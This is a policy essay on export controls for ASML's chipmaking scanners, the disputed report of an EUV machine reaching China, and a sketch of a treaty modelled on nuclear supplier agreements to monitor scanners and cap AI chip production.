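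*Chips bills poised for NDAA ride* (2026), a July news item from Senator Banks's office, reports that Senate leaders planned to add the bill to the annual defence bill. On 3 December Tim Scott, who chairs the Senate Banking Committee, backed the package of chip bills for the first time, according to Political Wire's *Tim Scott Endorses Chip Measures for Defense Bill* (2026). Faisal's *US Congress Moves to Ban Blackwell Chip Sales to China* (2026) reports that his was the last approval needed and that negotiators had softened the terms on servicing. Instead of facing an outright ban, ASML would need American permission to service restricted machines in China, so how much softer the terms are depends on how often the Commerce Department grants it.

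Congress had not passed the defence bill by 5 December but hoped to do so before the holiday recess. If the president signed it at the end of December and the 150 days ran from then, the Netherlands and Japan would have until about the end of May 2027. ASML expected China to provide about 20 per cent of its revenue in 2026, and JPMorgan estimated that the proposed controls could cut ASML's 2028 revenue by 10 per cent, according to the Taiwanese news report *美國會推 MATCH Act 擴大晶片設備禁令 歐盟艾司摩爾首當其衝* (葉, 2026).

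### The EUV machine that may have reached China

On 19 June 2026 Bloomberg reported that the US commerce secretary, Howard Lutnick, had told ASML's leaders in a series of meetings that he was concerned one of the company's EUV machines might have reached China. Reuters published ASML's response the same day (Shah, Dey and Peverieri, *ASML denies selling EUV chipmaking tool to China*). The company said it had "never shipped an EUV machine to China", nor any component, module or equipment "specially designed to be used in an EUV machine".

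Several senior American officials told Bloomberg that they had information about exports of equipment associated with EUV systems, including special systems for transporting them. They would not disclose the evidence because it was sensitive. Their statement and ASML's can both be true, because a transport system is not used *in* an EUV machine. Even if ASML sent such equipment to China, that would not show that it also sent a scanner.

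Tom's Hardware reported that Bloomberg had described an internal ASML presentation listing 314 EUV systems in operation and 26 retired, with none in China. The total of 340 roughly matches ASML's published sales, but those figures are too approximate to reveal one missing machine. According to the presentation, the scanners communicate continuously with ASML, which would notice an interruption, and customers cannot dismantle and reinstall one without ASML's help.

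An internal memo from the Dutch foreign ministry, *Vragen aan R over het bericht dat de Verenigde Staten ASML beschuldigen* (Ministerie van Buitenlandse Zaken, 2026), describes the Bloomberg story about the allegation as sharing rumours. A week later, in *Beantwoording vragen van het lid Hoogeveen (JA21)* (Sjoerdsma, 2026), the minister told parliament that the authorities had no grounds for enforcement at that time. He would not say whether the United States had shared any evidence.

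An independently checked register of all 340 machines could have settled most of the matter. It would have listed each machine's serial number, location and latest contact with ASML, and the checker would have compared these with service records, parts orders and findings from visits to a sample of factories. The 314 machines in operation should be fairly easy to check, since each one sends data, uses up parts and has an owner who can show it to a visitor.

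The 26 retired machines would be the hardest to check because they presumably send no data and need no parts. The checker would have to trace the mirrors, light source and other main modules of each one. A register of whole machines also could not rule out that loose parts had reached China. The team behind the prototype in Shenzhen reportedly used parts from older ASML machines, so American intelligence could have detected genuine ASML hardware there even if every EUV scanner was where it should be.

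A photograph or serial number from the American side would have given ASML something to trace. Without one, the company could show only that its own records were complete. The Dutch government was probably best placed to compare the American information with ASML's records, since it licenses the company's exports and regularly exchanges intelligence on export controls with Washington. It may have done so, but it has not said publicly whether it did.

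### Who has promised what

The buyer makes most of the promises about how a scanner will be used. For an individual export licence, EU law normally requires an end-use statement, in which the buyer declares what the goods are for. The buyer often also promises in it not to resell the goods without approval. The Ministerie van Buitenlandse Zaken (2025) told Nieuwsuur that before granting a licence it examines the exporter, the goods, the end user and the country of final destination, among other things. ASML told the same programme that a supplier cannot judge which Chinese chipmakers should face controls, and that national security is a task for governments.

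A chipmaker's promise is weaker than a state's because the company cannot bind its government, which might later order it to make chips for the army, and because a Dutch court would have trouble enforcing the promise in China. The Dutch government's practical remedy is to refuse further licences. This may be strong while the buyer depends on ASML for parts and new machines, but it weakens as Chinese suppliers improve.

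Sjoerdsma's answers of May and June 2026 describe the Dutch system in some detail but mention no promise from the Chinese government. One may still exist, but a system that licenses exports individually does not need one. In 1992, by contrast, Russia obtained written promises from China on military use and retransfer.

Most of the known understandings between governments are among supplier states, such as the unpublished one of January 2023. In June 2026 the Netherlands also joined Pax Silica, an American-led group concerned with the supply of chips and AI hardware. Its members include South Korea and the United States, which both have factories with EUV scanners. But according to IO+'s *Netherlands joins Pax Silica amid ASML export control row* (2026), membership rests on a declaration that imposes no legally binding restrictions.

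Suppose a South Korean chipmaker tried to sell a used EUV scanner to a Chinese firm. The Dutch government could complain that the chipmaker had broken any undertaking it gave with the licence, but the Dutch would have no promise from the South Korean government like the one the nuclear guidelines call for. They would have to rely on South Korean export law and American controls on resale. The sale would probably fail anyway, because the buyer would need ASML to move the scanner and keep it running.

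No international agency inspects scanners as the IAEA inspects enrichment plants, and the Wassenaar Arrangement has no inspectors. American officials check on some foreign buyers of controlled goods, but in China they need the government's cooperation. The data ASML collects from its machines come closest to continuous monitoring, but they belong to ASML, which has a commercial interest in what they show and collects them mainly to check whether the machines work.

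Inspecting scanners would also be harder than inspecting a centrifuge plant. Highly enriched uranium leaves particles that a laboratory can identify, and inspectors can check whether the quantities of material balance. A DUV scanner uses the same light to print a 7-nanometre chip as a 28-nanometre one, and leaves no comparable trace. To tell the two uses apart, an inspector would need to examine the masks, the finished wafers or the record of exposures for each layer, which are among the things chipmakers most want to keep secret.

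## Turning supplier control into treaty rights

The Dutch government can stop ASML from shipping or repairing a scanner, but no known agreement with a recipient state gives it a say over what the machine prints or who inspects it. A treaty could create such rights. Several proposals to limit AI by controlling scanners concentrate on who should be able to buy one. The nuclear agreements are a better model for terms that apply after delivery.

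### Proposals to limit AI through chipmaking machines

The most detailed proposal is a draft treaty from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a research group that expects superintelligent AI to cause human extinction if anyone builds it with present methods. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025) describes a coalition, led by the United States and China, that would ban large AI training runs and gather AI chips into monitored data centres.

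Article VI of the draft would have a technical body track every new AI chip from the factory to its data centre, and any plant it could not monitor would have to stop making them. Member states could normally sell AI chips to one another, but they would need the consensus of an Executive Council to sell the machines that make them. The Council would weigh the risk of the buyer diverting the machine or leaving the treaty. Scher and colleagues are stricter about machines because a chip is useful for only a few years, while a state could join, build up a chip industry and then withdraw. The Council could also cap yearly production to prevent stockpiling.

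The Council would start with two members, the United States and China, so ASML could not sell a scanner to a South Korean chipmaker unless China agreed. The Dutch government could still refuse a sale, since Article VI does not oblige states to sell, but it would have no vote on approving one. Scher and colleagues expect that the Council may add states with "specific leverage over AI development", a description that fits the Netherlands well.

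The draft also restricts trade in equipment for AI chips but lets members freely trade equipment for other advanced chips, and an EUV scanner can make both. If officials classified scanners by declared purpose, a member could import ten for phone chips and switch them to AI chips later. Classifying them by capability would close this gap, but then even a plant that made only phone chips would need the Council's consensus to replace a scanner.

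The earlier *Keep the Future Human* (2023) proposes that the United States, China and other countries that host advanced chip manufacturing negotiate an agreement and create an agency like the IAEA. Signatories would use export controls to restrict other countries' access to high-end hardware. Taken literally, this would include South Korea in the negotiations but leave out the Netherlands, which makes the scanners but not the most advanced chips.

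Writing in the Dutch newspaper *de Volkskrant* in 2026, Kritika Maheshwari and Otto Barten proposed that ASML sell its most advanced scanners only to organisations that uphold the rule of law and whose work on AI is safe, peaceful, sustainable and under democratic control. In *You can't address AI's risks by banning ASML's exports*, van Gerven (2026) says their main target was Elon Musk's planned chip venture, Terafab. Van Gerven shares their worries but argues that only international agreements can put meaningful guardrails on AI.

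There are good reasons to agree with him. Most scanners go to companies that print chips for many customers, so testing scanner buyers would miss the AI developers who buy the chips. Terafab is unusual because Musk also owns an AI developer. The Nuclear Suppliers Group tests its buyers too, but mostly on facts that officials can look up, such as whether a state has joined a treaty. Officials would find it much harder to decide whether a company develops AI under democratic control. Still, an international agreement needs to be enforced, and control over scanners could be a way to do that, so the two positions are closer than van Gerven's title suggests.

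Another opinion piece, summarised in AInauten's *From Bill Gates to Bernie Sanders, most agree the AI arms race*, calls for an EU ban on exporting ASML's machines to force a pause in AI. AInauten objects that this would hurt European industry first and speed up chip programmes in China and the United States. The ban would also work slowly, because the hundreds of EUV scanners already in factories would keep operating.

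MIRI's draft provides for monitoring in those factories, but it leaves the methods to an unwritten annex and gives the supplier state no special role. The nuclear agreements can help define both the methods and a role for the supplier.

### A sketch of a scanner supply agreement

The table outlines nine clauses that supplier and recipient states could agree on, as a separate treaty or as an annex to a wider AI treaty. No government has proposed them. "Washington" stands for the 1992 Treaty of Washington, and "NSG" for the guidelines of the Nuclear Suppliers Group.

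| Clause | Main terms | Nuclear model |
|---|---|---|
| Parties | States that make scanners or their main modules, and states whose plants use them | Washington: governments make the promises and bind companies through their own law |
| Covered items | EUV and immersion DUV scanners, about 20 listed modules, software, and copies | Washington, Article I; NSG, paragraph 9, on derived equipment |
| Permitted use | AI chips only from registered designs and within a yearly quota; other chips without limit | Washington, Article III; NSG, the 20 per cent ceiling |
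| Resale | Supplier states' consent before a scanner or listed module leaves the country; supervised scrapping | Washington, Article VI; Russia's 2007 protocol with China |
| Service records | A register of each scanner's location, listed modules and total exposures, updated every 90 days | IAEA accounting for nuclear material |
| Inspector access | Routine visits, visits at short notice, and instruments built into the scanner | IAEA safeguards |
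| Secrets | A reviewer releases only agreed types of data | Washington, Annex |
| Breach | Talks within a month, no new deliveries meanwhile, then possible loss of service | NSG, paragraph 17 |
| Surviving duties | Terms on use, resale, records, inspection and secrecy last as long as the machine does | Washington, Article XIV |

### Deciding who holds the supplier's rights

The centrifuges in New Mexico came from a company whose three home governments had already agreed on how to make export decisions. The home governments of scanner suppliers have no such agreement. ASML is Dutch, its mirrors and lasers come from Germany, and important light sources come from the United States. Japan makes its own DUV scanners.

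The United States also claims a say over the export of machines it does not make. *Why ASML is the EU's most Important Bargaining Chip* (van der Lugt, 2024) reports that the Dutch government approved an EUV export licence for China in 2018, and that the US government then pressed it to reconsider. By late November 2026, the EU was telling Washington not to impose its China chip restrictions on Europe, according to *EU pushes back against US bid to dictate China trade policy* (Euronews, 2026).

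The supplier states could copy the Almelo partners and require unanimity for new exports, so that each would have a veto. Requiring unanimity to renew servicing would work badly, since one government could shut down a foreign plant by withholding its vote. Service should therefore continue by default, and the suppliers should have to agree before anyone withdraws it.

For this to work, the United States would have to promise not to use its export rules to stop service that the treaty guarantees. Members of the Treaty of Cardiff made a similar promise not to use that treaty to impede the 1992 treaty with the United States. But the MATCH Act would move American policy in the opposite direction, so the American promise may be the hardest concession to get from any supplier.

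The United States would also be a recipient, because Intel runs EUV scanners in Oregon. It would have to accept the same inspections at Intel's plants that it wanted elsewhere. In 1992 it accepted peaceful-use and retransfer terms as a recipient, but those terms did not bring a supplier's inspectors into its factories.

Taiwan needs a separate arrangement because most governments do not recognise it as a state. Leaving it out would defeat the treaty's purpose, since the Taiwanese company TSMC makes around 90 per cent of the most advanced logic chips that go into AI processors. Scher and colleagues point to a nuclear precedent: Taiwan is outside the Non-Proliferation Treaty but considers itself bound by its principles, and the IAEA inspects Taiwan's nuclear sites under a three-way agreement with Taiwan and the United States.

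### Which parts to cover

The 1992 treaty covers centrifuge components as well as whole machines. A scanner has far more components than a centrifuge. When a researcher suggested broad export limits on chipmaking parts in 2025, Bits&Chips objected that the Dutch government lacks the capacity, expertise and infrastructure to vet every component.

The 340 EUV scanners in ASML's reported inventory contain 34 million parts, at 100,000 each. If the agreement listed only 20 modules per scanner, such as the light source, the main mirrors and the wafer stages, the register would have 6,800 entries. Officials could track that many, but a plant could still collect unlisted parts for study or repair.

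Copies of a supplier's equipment are harder to cover. The nuclear guidelines extend a supplier's rights to equipment "derived from" what it delivered, but the Netherlands would struggle to prove that a Chinese company had copied ASML's immersion scanner. It would not need that proof if recipient states put all their advanced scanners under the agreement, whoever made them. The nuclear suppliers moved in this direction in 1992, when they began to require safeguards on all of a buyer's nuclear material.

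### Permitted use without a 20 per cent line

The nuclear guidelines can cap enrichment at 20 per cent because enrichment is a property of the uranium, measured on a fixed scale. A scanner has no comparable limit because, as VerWey points out, chips made with EUV go into smartphones and self-driving systems as well as AI data centres.

A complete ban on AI chips would remove the need for quotas, but inspectors would still have to recognise an AI chip. It would also give up the benefits of using existing AI, which is why Scher and colleagues prefer monitored production and keep a ban as a fallback. A quota could allow worn-out chips to be replaced and some growth.

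Governments would first have to define an AI chip. In their notes on definitions, Scher and colleagues write that no clear boundary separates AI chips from others. In their notes on production, they write that AI chips are easy to tell from phone chips by their circuits for multiplying matrices and their large amounts of high-bandwidth memory (HBM), which makers stack beside the processor. Both statements are reasonable, because a large data-centre processor is easy to tell from a phone chip but a powerful gaming card is harder to classify.

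A performance threshold would settle such cases in principle, but governments would have to revise it as designs improved, and chipmakers would have an incentive to stay just below it. Many weaker chips can also do the work of one strong chip. For data centres, MIRI's draft addresses this by applying its threshold to the whole cluster, requiring monitoring of any cluster more powerful than 16 of Nvidia's H100 processors. A chip factory's operators cannot apply that rule because they don't know how customers will combine the chips.

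With a definition in place, inspectors could check the quota much as the IAEA checks uranium accounts. Each chip design needs its own masks, and a scanner could record how many wafers it exposed with each mask. Suppose the records show 1,000 wafers of a registered AI design, with 60 chips on each. Inspectors should be able to trace 60,000 chips, perhaps 40,000 that work and 20,000 rejects. If the packaging plant received only 38,000 working chips, the chipmaker would have to account for the other 2,000.

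This would reveal the plant's yield, one of its most valuable secrets. It also relies on honest registration, because a chipmaker could declare an AI design as a phone processor. Inspectors would have to examine masks or sample finished chips to catch this.

Deliveries of high-bandwidth memory (HBM) provide a separate check on processor output. Two or three companies dominate HBM production, and Scher and colleagues suggest monitoring it along with processor fabrication, packaging and key inputs such as EUV scanners. If a type of AI processor needs eight stacks of HBM and the makers deliver 800,000 stacks, chipmakers can complete at most 100,000 of those processors, plus any they build with older stock. A much larger output would need an explanation. A state could evade this check by designing AI chips that use other memory, but they would probably be slower.

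The scanner agreement would not have to control how the finished chips are used. MIRI's draft assigns that task to monitoring in data centres, where inspectors could use cameras and measurements of power and heat. On-chip mechanisms might eventually report how chips are used. Scher and colleagues, writing in late 2025, cite a 2024 estimate by Aarne and colleagues that ideal mechanisms would take two to five years to develop if they had to resist states that might secretly try to break them. Scher and colleagues knew of no significant progress since 2024 and still thought this estimate the most relevant. Governments that negotiated a scanner agreement before such mechanisms were ready could limit its permitted-use clause to the simpler aim of ensuring that every AI chip is counted.

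### Records, resale and retired machines

Service records are the part of the sketch that should work better for scanners than for centrifuges. ASML already collects data from running scanners, while Russia's plants in China needed hundreds of thousands of small, similar-looking centrifuges. MIRI's draft requires states to register their AI chip clusters by location and serial number and to update the list at least every 90 days. Scanner owners could register their machines the same way, and ASML's service data could be used to check the entries.

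The draft also requires 14 days' notice before anyone moves AI chips, and lets inspectors watch the move. Scanners are much harder to move than chips, so a similar rule for them would add little burden. Moving a scanner abroad would also require the supplier states' consent, and the new host state would have to join the agreement before the machine arrived. Many older DUV scanners have changed hands several times, so the first register would have gaps.

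MIRI's rule for broken chips is a useful model for retired scanners. Under that rule, states must treat a broken chip as a working one until inspectors certify its destruction, and they may not salvage its components without permission. The same rule for scanners would bar owners from stripping a retired machine without permission. Owners would object because used modules are valuable spares, so the agreement should allow them to reuse listed modules if they record where each one goes.

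### Comparing supplier-run, three-party and international inspection

Supplier-run inspection could begin soonest because ASML's engineers already visit the chip plants and understand the machines. Russia negotiated a similar right to send specialists to the enrichment plants it supplied to China. But ASML earns money from the chipmakers it would report on. Chipmakers might also start treating repair engineers as spies and give them less access, which would harm both maintenance and inspection.

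International inspectors would be more independent, but an agency would have to train them in lithography, which would increase the number of people who know how the machines work. After the Khan affair, supplier states would probably want a say over who received that training. The workload should be manageable, because the IAEA monitors more than 700 nuclear facilities, while Scher and colleagues estimate that only two or three plants support the manufacturing process behind most AI chips.

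Three-party inspection, which Russia, China and the IAEA used for Russian centrifuges, combines the two approaches. The supplier would explain what the scanner can measure, the recipient would identify its secrets, and the agency would approve the method and send the inspectors. This looks like the best choice for scanners. Its main drawback is that all three must agree on the method, so a recipient that wanted to delay inspection could keep raising objections. It would help to set a deadline after which the agency could use an interim method based on cameras and visits.

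Designers should plan for inspection before they build the next scanner model. The IAEA's *International Safeguards in the Design of Enrichment Plants* encourages this for enrichment plants because it avoids costly refits. It also suggests that operators and inspectors consider sharing equipment. ASML could build a sealed counter into each scanner to record every exposure and the mask used. The counter would digitally sign the record so that neither ASML nor the chipmaker could alter it unnoticed. Older scanners would need a retrofit or more frequent inspector visits.

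The 1992 Annex, under which a reviewer compares plant data with an agreed guide, is a starting point for protecting secrets. The reviewer's task was fairly easy because Urenco already knew most of what the American plant would generate. ASML, by contrast, does not know its customers' recipes and chip designs, which inspectors may need to see. Under MIRI's rules for training runs, inspectors study sensitive data on site and may not take it away. In a chip plant, they could compare a mask with its registered design in a closed room and report only whether the two match. ASML's secrets need the same protection from the agency and the chipmaker.

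Short-notice visits would be useful when one state suspects another of hiding a machine. In the dispute over the EUV scanner that may have reached China (see also Gore-Langton, 2026, *ASML denies US accusation an advanced machine reached China*), the United States could have named a factory and asked inspectors to look. Under MIRI's draft, the Executive Council approves these visits, and the Council's active decisions require consensus. Unless another article makes an exception, either China or the United States could therefore block a visit to its own territory. A scanner agreement should let a visit go ahead unless a large majority of members votes to stop it.

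### Responding to a breach

The 1992 treaty provides only for consultation in a dispute. Under the Nuclear Suppliers Group's fuller procedure, suppliers consult promptly to establish what happened and consider suspending deliveries while they talk. They then try to agree on a response, which may include ending nuclear trade with the recipient. If the IAEA's board finds that a state has broken its safeguards agreement, the suppliers hold a special meeting within a month.

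The scanner agreement could follow these steps but have the inspection agency decide whether there was a breach, so that the supplier would not be both accuser and judge. Deliveries of new scanners and upgrades would stop during the talks. Repairs would continue until the agency reported or a fixed deadline passed, because an accusation alone should not be enough to damage a plant. If the agency found against the recipient, the supplier states could end service.

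The nuclear guidelines also mention taking back delivered equipment. Taking back scanners would be as unrealistic as taking back centrifuges, because ASML would need weeks of cooperation from the punished state to pack up each machine. The main sanction would be to leave the scanners in place and stop supporting them.

### What withdrawing service is worth

A simple estimate shows how much a plant could still produce after it lost service:

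chips = scanners × exposures per hour × hours × uptime × working chips per wafer ÷ EUV exposures per wafer

The example uses these values:

- 10 EUV scanners (assumption);
- 220 exposures an hour for each scanner, which is ASML's specification for the NXE:3800E;
- 50 per cent uptime, which allows for repairs, idle time and slower exposures (assumption);
- 20 EUV exposures per wafer (assumption);
- 40 working AI chips per wafer (assumption);
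- 730 hours in a month.

With full service, the plant makes 803,000 exposures a month, enough for 40,150 wafers, or about 1.6 million chips. The table shows how many it could print if service ended and output fell steadily at each of three rates. These rates are also assumptions, because no EUV owner is known to have lost ASML's support.

| Case | 1 month | 3 months | 12 months |
|---|---|---|---|
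| Service continues | 1.6 million | 4.8 million | 19.3 million |
| Output halves every 12 months | 1.6 million | 4.4 million | 13.9 million |
| Output halves every 3 months | 1.4 million | 3.5 million | 6.5 million |
| Output halves every month | 1.2 million | 2.0 million | 2.3 million |

In the middle case, where output halves every three months, the plant loses only 11 per cent of its production in the first month but 66 per cent over the year. The threat of losing service is therefore serious for a government that wants a lasting chip industry but weak for one that wants as many chips as possible in the next few months.

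Switching production makes the problem worse. Suppose the agreement lets this plant use a tenth of its capacity for AI chips, or 160,000 a month and 1.9 million a year. If it breaks the agreement and uses all its scanners for AI chips, it could print 1.4 million in the first month in the middle case, almost nine times its monthly quota. Even if output then halved every month, the plant would print more AI chips in a year than the agreement allowed. A shortage of memory or packaging might stop it from finishing that many, which is a good reason to include both in any response to a breach.

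If the plant had stored enough spare parts and trained enough staff to run normally for six months before the decline began, it would make 14.8 million chips over the year in the middle case, instead of 6.5 million. The agreement should therefore limit stocks of the modules that wear out fastest. Owners would resist because a stopped scanner costs them a great deal, so the limit would have to allow enough spares for ordinary breakdowns.

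A plant could make more chips than estimated by stripping some scanners for parts to keep others running, or by moving some layers to DUV machines. The table counts chips in the month the scanner prints them, but a wafer can take up to six months to finish, so many would emerge later. The chips the state already owned would keep working.

A remote shutdown would work much faster, if ASML can actually disable the machines in Taiwan that way, as Bloomberg reported. Few recipients would knowingly accept this capability, because a hacker or a hostile government might also use it. If a recipient did accept it, the agreement should require both the supplier and the inspection agency to approve any shutdown.

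### Duties that outlast the agreement

Scher and colleagues worry about a state that joins an agreement, builds a chip industry and then leaves. The 1992 treaty deals with a similar risk by keeping its main duties in force for as long as the supplied equipment remains in the recipient's territory or under its control. A scanner agreement could copy this provision almost word for word. It should also keep the consultation clause in force, which the 1992 treaty does not do.

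The enrichment model suits scanners less well over long periods. Nearly all the scanners ASML has sold in the past 30 years are still in use, so the duties could last for decades. A machine that prints advanced AI chips today may be harmless by then. The parties could review each model of scanner every ten years and end the duties on those that no longer matter, much as the 1992 duties end once everyone agrees that the equipment is no longer usable for relevant nuclear work.

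The 1992 promise also covers the uranium the plant produces and any plutonium that later forms from it. Under an equivalent rule for scanners, AI chips would carry the same promise after they leave the factory. Chips suit such a rule better than uranium in one respect, because makers can give every chip its own serial number, whereas governments can swap the legal status of two tonnes of uranium because they are interchangeable. But the rule would only be practical for AI chips above the threshold, since nobody could enforce it for the processors in billions of phones.

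A state that has left the agreement may refuse inspections even if the terms still require it to allow them. The supplier states would then again have to rely on withdrawing service.

### Objections to supplier rights

One objection is that a supplier with a legal right to cut off service might invoke AI safety to gain a trade advantage. ASML wants to sell machines, the Netherlands benefits from those sales, and the United States has chipmakers that compete with Chinese ones.

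According to Tom's Hardware, a European think tank has explored limits on DUV scanner exports as a possible next step if talks with Beijing fail. PC Gamer describes the idea as a response to Chinese restrictions on rare earths, metals that many electronics makers need. Such a cut-off would be unrelated to how China used the scanners.

The best protection for recipients is a rule that suppliers can withdraw service only after an independent finding of a breach. Suppliers could then no longer threaten to withdraw service in trade disputes. They may not want to give up that freedom, since it is part of what makes control over scanners valuable to them. But recipients have little reason to accept inspections if their service remains as uncertain as before.

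Export limits may also conflict with world trade law. Anna-Alexandra Marhold, a specialist in international economic law at Leiden, said in 2023 that the planned Dutch limits most likely conflicted with World Trade Organization rules and that China would contest them (Universiteit Leiden, *Anna-Alexandra Marhold in Dutch newspaper NRC*, 2023). States that had accepted the limits in a treaty would be less likely to bring such a case, but a state outside the treaty still could. The suppliers would then presumably invoke national security in their defence.

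Another objection is that the threat of a cut-off alone gives a recipient a reason to build its own machines. ASML's finance chief doubts that further export limits would hold back Chinese chip technology, according to Nieuws.nl's *ASML kritisch op Amerikaans exportverbod* (2026). PC Gamer estimates that losing European and American parts would set China's chipmaking back temporarily, by several years or perhaps a decade.

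A treaty could reduce this incentive by guaranteeing service to states that comply, but it could not remove the incentive, because a government may want its own scanner industry anyway. Supplier rights are therefore best used to bring states into an agreement while they still depend on foreign machines. Rights tied only to ASML's machines would lose value as domestic scanners entered service, but inspection that covers all advanced scanners from the start can continue after the recipient learns to build them.

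The strongest objection concerns existing owners, who bought their machines under contracts that did not mention AI quotas or inspectors. *The U.S. reportedly wants the Netherlands to stop fixing advanced chipmaking tools* (Lim, 2024) reported in April 2024 that Washington wanted the Dutch to end repairs on machines already sold to China. To the owners, ending repairs would change the terms of a sale after the supplier has been paid.

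When the nuclear suppliers began to require safeguards on all of a buyer's nuclear material, they exempted agreements and contracts dated 3 April 1992 or earlier. A similar exemption for scanners would leave out every EUV machine now in operation and thousands of DUV ones, so the scanner agreement would have little effect for years.

Recipient governments would instead have to consent on behalf of their chipmakers and bind them by domestic law. They would need something in return, such as guaranteed parts and upgrades for a fixed number of years, and perhaps compensation for plants that had to cut AI chip production. Samsung and TSMC might value a guarantee that also protected them from sudden American restrictions. Chinese chipmakers would probably ask for more, since they already have several hundred immersion scanners and expect domestic replacements. If China refused, its chipmakers would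 have no obligations under the treaty, and the supplier states could only decide, as they do now, whether to keep servicing the machines.
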